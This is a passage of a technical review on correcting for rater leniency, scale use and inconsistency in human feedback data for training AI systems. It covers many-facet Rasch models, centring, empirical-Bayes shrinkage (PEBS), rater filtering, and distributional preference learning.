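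The zero points would roughly match if the same raters had scored every system in the same proportions. This may be nearly true, since most raters scored every system's summary of an article, but then correcting for severity should not have changed the ranking much. If the systems had different raters, their scores would need correcting, but separate fits couldn't do that.

The ranking could also have changed because converting scores to log-odds stretches the ends of the scale. Suppose every summary from one system has an 80% chance of being called acceptable, while half of another system's summaries have a 50% chance and half have a 99% chance. The first system has the higher average probability, 80% against 74.5%, but the lower average log-odds, 1.39 against 2.30. The order reverses even though no rater is lenient or severe. OpenAI's data has so many 7s that this effect could be large,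 and it might explain why the larger human-feedback model moved up even in the analysis without rater terms.

There was also little data for each fit. Eckes cites Linacre's guideline of at least 10 scores in each category, or 70 per rater when each rater has their own thresholds on a seven-point scale. Dividing 6,312 ratings by 19 systems and 15 raters gives about 22 for each rater and system. If each "rating" is a set of four scores, there were about 89 scores, but most raters seldom used the lower categories and would still have had fewer than 10 scores in those. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that small samples may have made many of the threshold estimates noisy.

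A joint analysis of all the systems would have been more convincing. They tried one with a term for the system, but the software couldn't estimate it. One possible reason is that every summary comes from only one system, so the model can't separate the summary's quality from the system's. Winsteps describes the same problem in a model with one term for a student, John, and another for being male. One of its solutions is to leave out the group term and average the individual estimates afterwards. Here, that would mean fitting all the summaries together with one severity per rater, then averaging the estimated quality of each system's summaries. If the two human-feedback models still ranked highest, severity would be a much more plausible explanation.

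The evidence about the raters is stronger than the evidence about the systems. Comparisons between raters within one fit don't depend on where its zero is, and raters 2, 6 and 8 were estimated as lenient across multiple fits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present the work only as a proof of concept and want the results confirmed with more ratings and more aspects of quality.

### What a severity estimate leaves out

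The model measures severity only relative to the other raters. Eckes set the average severity of his raters to 0. A constraint like this is necessary because adding 1 to every rater's severity and 1 to every response's quality leaves all the predictions unchanged. If all 15 of OpenAI's raters were too generous, the model would count their shared generosity as higher summary quality. To detect this, a developer needs trusted scores for some responses from outside the group, such as careful ratings by experts, and has to assume those scores are right.

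The model also assumes that all the scores reflect one underlying quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked this and found that the four scores for a summary mostly rose and fell together, as they should if the assumption holds. But the same rater gave all four, so a halo effect would have produced the same pattern. The assumption is riskier for chat responses, which can be accurate but rude, or friendly but wrong. If one rater cares mainly about accuracy and the others mainly about tone, that rater will seem severe on friendly, wrong answers and lenient on rude, accurate ones. These differences may average out to a severity of about 0, leaving a high outfit as the only sign that anything is unusual.

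A single severity estimate may not describe a rater well, even when quality is measured on one scale. Eckes tested whether raters were equally severe on the three criteria used to score each essay. In 10 of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion (18.5%), the scores differed from the model's predictions by more than chance would readily explain. The same was true of only 3.9% of the combinations of rater and essay, about what chance alone would produce. The raters were therefore fairly consistent in severity from essay to essay but often stricter on one criterion than on another. A developer can add a term to the model for each combination of rater and criterion, but this requires more data.

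The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) addresses another common assumption, that a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order in which they see the responses. Under this assumption, a rater who starts out lenient and becomes strict would get a single severity somewhere in between, which is wrong for both the early and the late scores. Eckes passes on Linacre's suggestion to enter a rater whose behaviour changes after extra training as two raters, one before the training and one after. A developer could do the same with the first and second halves of any rater's work, as long as other people also rated enough of the responses in each half.

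## How can scores be corrected for each rater's scale?

The simplest correction is centring, which means subtracting a rater's average score from each of their scores. It doesn't require a statistical model. Suppose the lenient rater from the earlier example gives responses A and B scores of 5 and 6, an average of 5.5, and the severe rater gives them 2 and 3, an average of 2.5. After centring, both raters' scores are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B.

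Centring assumes that a high average is a sign of leniency, so it makes mistakes when a rater really did get better responses. Suppose two raters have no offset at all, but the first scores responses that deserve 5, 6 and 7 while the second scores responses that deserve 2, 3 and 4. Both sets of scores become −1, 0 and +1. The response that deserves a 5 now has a lower score than the one that deserves a 4, although the raw scores had them in the right order. Leaving out noise, the general rule is

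centred score = quality of the response − average quality of that rater's responses

Centring, which subtracts each rater's average from their scores, removes the rater's offset but introduces an error that depends on the average quality of their batch. It makes scores more accurate if raters differ in leniency more than their batches differ in average quality. Assigning responses at random helps, because large random batches have similar averages. If the quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of a random batch typically differs from the overall average by about 0.5 points with four responses and 0.1 with a hundred.

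Giving each rater a similar mix of items also helps. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had professional raters mark errors in machine translations, and gave each rater about the same number of passages from every translation system. The raters' average scores still differed from the overall mean by up to about 20% for English to German and 30% for Chinese to English. Because the batches were so similar, most of the difference probably came from the raters, so it makes sense to subtract each rater's difference from the mean. But adjusting the total score this way doesn't correct for differences in which kinds of error raters mark. One rater marked fewer accuracy errors and more awkward phrasing than the others, and another hardly ever marked phrasing as awkward.

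### Dividing by each rater's spread

Centring removes differences in offset but not in slope. If one rater gives three responses 40, 50 and 60 and another gives them 20, 50 and 80, the second rater's gaps are still three times as large after centring. Standardising removes this difference as well:

standardised score = (score − rater's mean) / standard deviation of the rater's scores

The standard deviations are 10 and 30, so both sets of scores become −1, 0 and +1.

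WMT, an annual competition for machine translation systems, has ranked systems by standardised scores for years. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, shows how the result depends on what else a rater happened to see:

| All scores in the batch | Standardised value of a 50 |
|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | +0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

The three batches could come from raters with different habits. But the 0 could also be a translation that the organisers damaged on purpose to check whether raters were paying attention, and the 100 could be a professional human translation. In simulations based on real WMT data, Knowles found that including a very good or very bad system could change how the other systems ranked, so standardising removed more than the differences between raters. The problem was worse in some of the data because the software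 gave each batch of work its own ID, which made the "rater's mean" the mean of a single batch.

The standard deviation is also an unreliable guide to how a rater uses the scale. A rater who saw only responses of similar quality will have a small spread, and dividing by it magnifies trivial differences. An erratic rater's random errors increase the spread, so dividing by it shrinks the real differences. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and a true gap of 1 point becomes 0.71. WMT has to remove anyone who gives every translation the same score, because their standard deviation is 0 and scores can't be divided by it.

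### Estimating an offset and a slope

A developer can avoid mistaking differences between batches for differences between raters by using a linkage set of items that raters score in common, as WMT did in 2022 with its "calibration sets". Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that raters used the 0 to 100 scale very differently even when they scored the same translations. These differences can't come from the material, so the mean and standard deviation of a rater's calibration scores are a much safer basis for correcting the rest of that rater's scores.

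With shared responses, the developer can also fit a line that relates one rater's scores to a common scale. Suppose three shared responses have averages of 2, 4 and 6 across many raters, and one cautious rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. The line that fits is

rater's score = 2 + 0.5 × quality

so the rater has an offset of 2 and a slope of 0.5. To put the rater's other scores on the common scale, the developer reverses the equation:

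corrected score = (score − 2) / 0.5

A 5 from this rater becomes a 6, and a 3 becomes a 2.

Dividing by the slope magnifies the noise along with the real differences. If this rater's scores typically contain 0.8 points of noise, dividing by the slope of 0.5 raises it to 1.6. With a slope of 0.1, the same noise would become 8 points, more than the entire seven-point scale. Corrected scores from very cautious raters, whose slopes are small, should therefore count for less.

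A correction estimated in one setting may also be wrong in another. Knowles and Lo found that raters gave a repeated sentence slightly lower scores if they had just seen a damaged translation of the sentences around it. A rater's offset can therefore depend on the surrounding text, and a single correction for each rater doesn't account for that.

### When nothing is known about the scales

Real raters' scales may not be linearly related. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe two reviewers who score from 0 to 1. The first reviewer's 0.2 means the same as the second's 0.1, but the first's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. A line through these two points would convert the first reviewer's 0.4 into 1.7, which is above the scale's maximum of 1.

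Wang and Shah assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores. Many researchers had believed that only each reviewer's ranking is then of any use. If two reviewers score one item each, neither has ranked anything, so it would be impossible to do better than a coin toss. Wang and Shah prove that it is possible, provided that chance decides who scores which item and that the choice between the items is also partly random:

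probability of choosing the item with the higher score = ½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

The gap is the difference between the two scores. In the earlier example, response A deserves a 3 and B deserves a 4, and the lenient and severe raters have offsets of +2 and −1:

| Who scores what | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater scores A, severe rater scores B | 5 | 3 | 17% |
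| Severe rater scores A, lenient rater scores B | 2 | 6 | 90% |

Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule chooses the better response about 53% of the time. Always choosing the higher score would be right only in the second case, or 50% of the time. The random rule does better because the gap between the scores is larger when the lenient rater gets the better response, and this remains true for any pair of scales where one rater always scores higher than the other. No fixed rule can guarantee to beat guessing for every possible pair of scales. Comparing the means or medians of two separate groups of reviewers can't guarantee this either, however many reviewers there are.

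The improvement is small, and the rule does badly when reviewers have no bias. In Wang and Shah's simulations, when one reviewer always scored a full point too high, the rule was right about 55% of the time. When both reviewers were perfectly accurate, it was right just over 60% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right. Scores from different raters therefore contain some information even without assumptions about their scales, but much less than two scores from the same rater.

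Wang and Shah also quote John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who experimented with normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". One possible reason is that reviewers' scales don't follow a simple rule. Another is that each reviewer scores too few papers for even an offset to be estimated reliably.

### Shrinkage

The average of a few scores depends heavily on luck, so a rater who looks very lenient after four ratings is probably less lenient than that. Shrinkage accounts for this by applying only part of the observed correction:

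weight = variance of offsets / (variance of offsets + noise variance / number of ratings)

correction = weight × observed offset

The variance of offsets measures how much raters really differ in leniency. Suppose it is 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, so that offsets typically differ from the average by 10 points, and the noise variance is 400, or typically 20 points per rating. The table shows what happens to a rater whose scores have been 20 points too high on average. The last three columns show the average squared error that remains in raters' scores because of their offsets, with no correction, the full correction and the shrunken one:

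| Ratings | Weight | Correction | Error with none | Error with full | Error with shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 16 | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 18 | 100 | 11 | 10 |

After four ratings, the noise in a rater's average is as large as the real differences between raters, so the best guess is that half of the 20-point offset is luck, and the developer subtracts 10 points. After 36 ratings, the developer subtracts 18. Subtracting the full observed offset after a single rating would make the error four times as large as it would be with no correction. This may have been the mistake at Langford's conference.

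A developer has to estimate both variances from the data. If the observed offsets after four ratings have a variance of 200, and noise accounts for 400 / 4 = 100 of it, the other 100 comes from real differences between raters. Sometimes the estimated noise exceeds the observed variance. The developer then sets the variance of the real offsets to 0, which makes the weight 0 and treats all raters alike. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it also estimates what a typical rater is like from the data.

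### PEBS

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, applies per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage to both offsets and slopes in RLHF data. The method requires a record of who gave each score, so Raj used the PRISM dataset.

The first step is to train one reward model on preferences from all the raters together. Raj used a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which picked the preferred response in 64% of pairs from people it hadn't trained on. The reward model's score then takes the place of the response's quality, and PEBS fits a line for each rater:

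rater's score = offset + slope × reward model's score + noise

Next, PEBS estimates how much the offsets and slopes really vary between raters, as in the example above. Finally, it shrinks each rater's offset and slope towards the average. It shrinks a slope more if the rater has given few ratings or if the responses they rated all had similar rewards, because chance variation in the ratings can then change the slope a lot. PEBS doesn't change the reward model.

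PEBS uses the result to predict the score a particular rater would give a new response. This is the reverse of converting the rater's scores to a common scale, but it uses the same two numbers. For PRISM, Raj estimated a variance of 116 for the offsets and about 552 for the noise, not far from the 100 and 400 in the example. The 1,394 raters in the main test had each given between 6 and 144 ratings, so the weight on a rater's own offset ranges from about 0.56 to 0.97.

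Raj repeatedly fitted the lines to four fifths of each person's ratings and predicted the remaining fifth:

| How the reward model's scores become predictions | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No offset or slope | 27.13 |
| One offset and slope for everyone | 25.52 |
| An offset and slope for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for everyone. Separate lines without shrinkage already reduced it by 7.02%, so most of the gain comes from treating raters separately. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. On PRISM, knowing how high a person usually scores therefore matters far more than knowing how much of the scale they use.

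### Does PEBS measure leniency?

The gain from offsets still appeared after Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, which left no real information in them. The gain therefore comes from knowing each person's average score, and PRISM has too little linkage to show whether a high average comes from generosity or good responses. The reward model doesn't solve this problem, because its rewards are comparable only within one prompt. PEBS predicts the next score better whether the average reflects generosity or quality, as long as the participant keeps getting responses of similar quality. But using the same offsets to correct PRISM scores could remove some real differences in quality, as centring does.

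Stricter tests support this concern. In the main test, ratings from one conversation could appear in both the fitting and test data, so an offset could partly reflect how well that conversation went. When Raj kept whole conversations out of the fitting data, the gain fell to 5.88%, with 4.70% from offsets alone. P-GenRM, which sorts users into types learned from data, did better in this test, with a gain of 8.13%. When Raj fitted PEBS to each person's earlier ratings and tested it on their later ones, the gain was 7.55%, so people's rating habits seem to have been fairly stable while they took part.

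The better evidence on leniency comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It has 15,000 ratings, which suggests that everyone rated every prompt. If so, differences between people's averages must come from the raters rather than the prompts. PEBS reduced the error by 9.66% on this dataset. Oddly, shrinking only the offsets or only the slopes increased the error, so the finding that offsets matter most may not hold beyond PRISM.

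Demographic data can't replace a rater's own ratings. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political views or English fluency predicted raters' offsets and slopes. Only the link between gender and offset was clear, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation.

### Why the predicted preference stays the same

PEBS can't improve predictions of which response a rater will prefer, because multiplying rewards by a positive slope and adding an offset doesn't change their order. Suppose the reward model gives two responses 1.5 and 0.5. The predicted scores are 80 and 60 for a rater with an offset of 50 and a slope of 20, and 37.5 and 32.5 for a rater with an offset of 30 and a slope of 5. A negative slope would reverse the order, but only one of the 1,394 raters had one, and it was just below zero. Predictions were right for 68.34% of pairs both with PEBS and with one line for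 everyone.

PEBS corrects for how raters use the scale but cannot represent what they value, so it will predict that a rater who cares about accuracy and one who cares about warmth prefer the same response.

The correction can still affect training wherever the size of a score matters. Raj found that PEBS reduced the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7% on average. But the loss for the median pair barely changed, so a minority of pairs accounted for the gain. Raj attributes the gain to raters with unusual offsets. This is puzzling because a rater's offset cancels from the loss when that rater scored both responses. The raters' slopes are a more likely explanation.

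### What happened in training

Raj reports two tests of training a policy on corrected rewards. In the first, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a Qwen model with rewards from Skywork, an existing reward model. Training collapsed with uncorrected rewards once the policy had drifted a certain distance from its starting model, but not with rewards corrected by PEBS. A judge scored the corrected version 2.16 higher.

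The paper describes this test in one sentence, without identifying the judge or its scale, or explaining how separate corrections for many raters were combined to train one policy. The result may also have a simpler explanation. Multiplying a reward by a rater's slope has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β, the strength of the penalty for drifting, by that slope, so a smaller slope acts like a stronger penalty. Adjusting β for the uncorrected reward would show whether correcting for individual raters adds anything, but Raj doesn't report such a test.

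In the second test, Raj used the corrected reward to relabel the better response in each pair, then trained a new policy on these labels with DPO. The new policy's accuracy on pairs from people left out of training rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and by 12.90 for Mistral 7B. The Mistral result is an average of seven runs, all positive, while the Llama result comes from one run.

These gains are large, but I doubt that they come from correcting the raters' scales. If one rater's offset and positive slope apply to both responses in a pair, the corrected and uncorrected rewards rank the responses in the same order, so the correction shouldn't change the new labels. The gains could come instead from replacing people's noisy choices with a reward model's consistent ones. Raj could test this by also relabeling the pairs with the uncorrected reward and comparing the results.

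### Where PEBS fails

PEBS needs at least five ratings per person. With about three, it predicted worse than a single line for everyone, so Raj recommends using the common line until a person has five ratings. The earlier table shows that shrinkage with the right weights should help on average even after one rating, so this failure suggests that the weights are unreliable when PEBS fits a line to only three points. Separate lines without shrinkage did much worse and needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line.

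PEBS also fails on some kinds of data. It assumes that offsets, slopes and noise roughly follow a bell curve, which isn't true of MultiPref, where raters choose from five levels of preference between two responses. Raj's formula uses a short pilot to predict the gain from the variances and the number of ratings per person. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets with other kinds of feedback, including PRISM, but for MultiPref it predicted a gain of 17.96% and the actual gain was 0.47%.

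PEBS had its worst results on HelpSteer2. With reward models trained to predict coherence, it reduced the error by 42% when the underlying model was Phi-3, but increased it by 171% with Llama 3 and by 110% with Yi-1.5. We can't learn much about leniency from these figures, because the HelpSteer2 files Raj used don't identify the raters. The paper describes the groups as prompts in one place and as the five qualities in another, with each quality treated as if it were a rater. The failures may still be a useful warning, because the Llama and Yi reward models gave nearly the same coherence score to everything, and a slope is hard to estimate when the rewards barely vary. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS helped with all three reward models Raj tried, including one based on a smaller Llama.

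Even on PRISM, PEBS made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 raters, or 28.1%. Shrinkage reduces the average error across raters, but it can make the estimate for any one of them worse. If a truly severe rater has given only six ratings, shrinkage pulls their offset towards the average, as if part of their severity were due to chance. Raj warns that if people from underrepresented groups have given fewer ratings, shrinkage will remove more of what makes their scores distinctive, and recommends checking the results for these raters separately.

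### Learning how to combine raters

A developer can also train a model to combine the raters' scores without specifying offsets or slopes. Kagrecha and colleagues trained a neural network this way to predict survey answers. Each person always has the same place in the network's input, so the network can learn that one person's 2 usually goes with other people's 3. They compared the network with a weighted average of the observed answers and a typical distribution of answers, which is a form of shrinkage that ignores who gave which answer.

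The network's advantage grew with the number of answer levels. To match the average of 18 people, it needed about 17 people when answers were only positive or negative, but about 10 when they had five levels. Overall, it needed 44% fewer people in Kagrecha and colleagues' five-level test and 54% fewer with eleven levels. The 29% reduction given earlier is smaller because it was based on a measure of success closer to RLHF losses.

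The saving shrinks further once the network's training data is counted. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 questions. Averaging 20 people per question takes 200,000 answers. A network that needs only 14 people per question takes 140,000. Its training targets take another 20,000, from a second group of 20 people who answer 1,000 of the questions. The total is 160,000, a saving of 20%. This assumes the same people answer every question. With a thousand raters who each see a few dozen responses, as in HelpSteer2, nearly all of the input would be missing, and the developer would need to redesign the network.

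Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tested a similar idea without human raters. Ten AI judges each scored 2,000 responses on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. Another AI model gave each response an overall score while playing one of 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a CEO. The team trained models to predict the overall score from the judges' ten scores. The best model explained 57.8% of the variance in that score, compared with 49.8% for the judges' mean stretched to the same scale. Fitting an offset and a slope to the mean raised its figure to 54.4%, so simple rescaling accounted for more than half of the improvement.

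When the team then made the judges too harsh, too generous or too fond of the middle of the scale, the plain mean explained up to 40% less of the variance than before. The trained models held up well because they had learned how each judge used the scale and could adjust for it. Distorting the characters' scores did more damage, because those were what the models were learning to predict. With random noise in 30% of those scores, the models still explained more than half of the variance. But when the team shifted half of the characters' scores by up to 2 points out of 10, or squeezed them into the range from 2 to 8, the models explained less than 40%. A trained aggregator can therefore correct biased raters if it has a reliable target to learn from, but it will also learn any bias in that target.

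Neither team trained a reward model on critiques from real raters.

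## When is an unusual rating an error, and when a minority view?

Suppose ten people score a chatbot's reply to someone whose father is dying. Nine give it about 80 out of 100 and one gives it 20. The tenth rater may have clicked without reading, or may have taken "helpful" to mean informative when the others took it to mean comforting. They may be a nurse who saw that the reply recommends a dangerous dose of morphine. Or they may object on principle to a machine consoling a grieving family. A developer should ignore the score if it was careless, clarify the instructions if raters read them differently, trust the nurse if the dose is wrong, and decide how much weight to give the objection to machine comfort.

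The score is 20 in all four cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell them apart:

| Explanation | Same item again | Item in other words | Checkable facts | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Score changes | Score changes | Don't support the score | No pattern |
| Different reading | Score stays | Score changes if the new words settle the meaning | Don't support the score | Unusual wherever the ambiguous word matters |
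| Knowledge | Score stays | Score stays | Support the score | Unusual mainly in the rater's own field |
| Values | Score stays | Score stays | Don't settle the matter | Unusual wherever the same value is at stake |

None of these signs is conclusive. A rater who gives 50 to everything without reading it will pass the repeat test. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF measures real preferences, point out that someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" can do so every time. Developers would have to interview raters, or compare how different groups answer each question, to discover such a misreading. The developer can easily check the facts if the nurse's critique mentions the dose, but can't know what to check from a score of 20 alone.

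### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues start from survey research. In 1964, Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues think that some ratings of AI responses are like this, and distinguish four kinds of response:

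| Kind of response | What happens | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask better questions and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the response | Fix the task or screen the raters |
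| Genuine preference | The rating reflects the rater's values or tastes | Train on it, and represent differences between raters |

Researchers searched the PRISM dataset for people who had scored the same thing more than once, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 44 inconsistent cases with the same prompt, response and model. One person had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps having found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Of the remaining cases, four were artefacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a response that merely repeated the prompt, and one was a genuine but unsettled preference.

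The team classified these cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. They matched the cases on prompt, response and model but not on the earlier conversation, and differences in that conversation might justify some of the differences they found.

The rate of inconsistent ratings in PRISM is unclear. In the main results, 136 of 683 very similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were. The larger pool has about 31 pairs per person, although each person had only about five conversations. It probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which can deserve different scores. The team's claim that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on more than half of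 similar pairs seems to be based on this larger pool.

There is clearer evidence in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the harm ratings used to test PEBS, in which all 100 raters scored the same 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. In four more pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, but 7.9% of the time people scored the milder one more than 15 points higher.

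One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so either the wording swayed many people or the requests weren't quite equivalent. The averages in the other two equivalent pairs differed by about a point or less.

### Removing the less consistent half

To test how inconsistent raters affect the combined result, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure for each rater. They had AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

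inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of equally many of that rater's scores picked at random

A ratio well below 1 means a rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the scores.

The team then split the raters at the median ratio. The paper doesn't report how many people this removed, but a median split of 100 raters would remove about 50, yet the paper describes the filter as "removing only the most inconsistent annotators". According to the summary, filtering flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points.

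The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half. Because the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points. The team also repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and decided by majority vote whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). The headline figure may be the sum of the two (28 labels, or 18.7%), although filtering out the inconsistent raters would account for only the first 17.

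Some labels would probably flip whichever half the team removed, because PluriHarms consists mostly of prompts deliberately chosen to be borderline. Removing random halves would show how many flips to expect by chance.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't think the filter removed ordinary noise, because less consistent raters tended to be more permissive (the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65). But they didn't find that it removed an identifiable group with distinct views either, since demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from how particular raters respond to particular topics, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

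However, careless raters can look permissive too. Someone who clicks at random averages 50 on every prompt, which is too low for a prompt that deserves 80 and too high for one that deserves 10. If the filter mostly removed careless raters, the removed raters' scores should be too low on harmful prompts and too high on harmless ones. Raters with a more permissive view should score borderline prompts lower without scoring harmless ones higher. Researchers could test this with the PluriHarms ratings.

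The inconsistency ratio can also penalise good judgment. Suppose five prompts about privacy deserve harm scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. A rater who gives exactly these scores has a variance of 800 within the theme. A second rater, who gives all five a 90 because privacy is a sensitive subject, has a variance of 0 and looks perfectly consistent. Filtering by this ratio would favour the rater who judges by subject alone and raise the average harm score, as the filter did in PluriHarms.

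### Filtering by repeated items

Filtering raters by their consistency on repeated items is fairer than filtering them by their agreement with others. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. A rater with an unusual but stable view passes this test, whereas HelpSteer2's filter, which kept the three raters who agreed most, would often discard that person's ratings.

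The method needs about 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is a lot when each rater does little work. The average HelpSteer2 rater judged about 32 of the published pairs, so 15 repeats would increase each rater's work by nearly half.

Developers also should not treat every change of mind as an error. Someone who chooses response A three times out of four may have a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such answers can be reasonable. If a developer keeps only raters who never change their answers, the reward model will become too confident.

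### What pooling does to a minority

Removing careless raters doesn't settle what to do with the disagreement that remains. If the developer simply pools everyone's comparisons, the result can be bad for a minority, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is. They prove that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

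Borda count of a response = average probability that a rater prefers it to another response

At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each response against all the others equals its actual win rate. A response with a higher reward also has a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the responses in the same order as the actual win rates do. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to come up.

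One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US with the cost. They suggest that 80% of the users might be high-income, but don't put numbers on how much each answer is worth to students. Suppose the values are these:

| Students | Share of raters | Answer with the grant | Answer without it |
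|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 6 | 7 |
| Lower-income | 20% | 10 | 1 |
| Average value | | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Mentioning the grant has the higher average value, but 80% of raters prefer the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer higher by log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. If students instead scored the answers and their scores matched these values, a reward model trained with squared error would favour mentioning the grant.

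With two responses, the Borda count is just a majority vote. With three, it can disagree with both the majority and the average:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Value to 40% of raters | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average value | 6.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting rewards put B about 0.3 above A, so the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C in the data, A would have the higher reward.

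Pooling doesn't always cause such problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rewards rank responses by average value if the hidden differences are independent and have the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. Carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions, since a careless rater can misjudge any response, but values don't, since they make a person like some responses and dislike others. Pooling is therefore safer when unusual ratings are careless mistakes than when they come from a minority with consistent views.

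No algorithm can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how much each rater cares. Scores can record this, but they bring back leniency and exaggeration. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Predicting the disagreement

Instead of removing unusual ratings or averaging them away, a developer can train a reward model to predict how much people will disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this by replacing the single reward for each response with a distribution. In one version, the model predicts an average reward and a standard deviation for each response, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

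P(A preferred to B) = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large predicted variance is a sign that people judge the response differently.

They tested the method on Anthropic's dialogues. Raters had chosen the more helpful response for half the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half. The reward model's training data didn't show which question the raters had answered, so this was a good test of whether the method could detect different interpretations of "better". The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two together. The method had therefore detected that the combined data lacked some relevant information.

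Next, they used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A second version of their method, which predicts a probability for each of several reward levels, did worse (32.1%) when they scored each answer by its average predicted reward. When they instead used the lowest 1% of the predicted distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell slightly, from 68.2% for the ordinary model to 66.2%. They didn't train a policy with these reward models.

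Ghafouri and colleagues object that methods like this assume there are real preferences to represent. The model can learn a wide distribution from careless ratings as easily as from thoughtful disagreement. Scoring by the lowest 1% makes this problem worse because it gives the most influence to whoever dislikes a response most, even if that person clicked at random. A developer can address much of this objection by first checking the raters with repeated items.

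Another option is to train separate reward models for different people or groups. PluriHarms treats disagreement as information, and found that adapting safety models to individual raters improved predictions of their harm ratings. People with more experience of online toxicity gave slightly higher harm scores, and men, liberals and more educated people gave slightly lower ones, but traits like these explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Separate models for demographic groups would therefore miss most of the disagreement. Models for individuals need many ratings from each person, and shrinkage can make people with few ratings look more typical than they are.

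### Telling a generous rater from a partisan one

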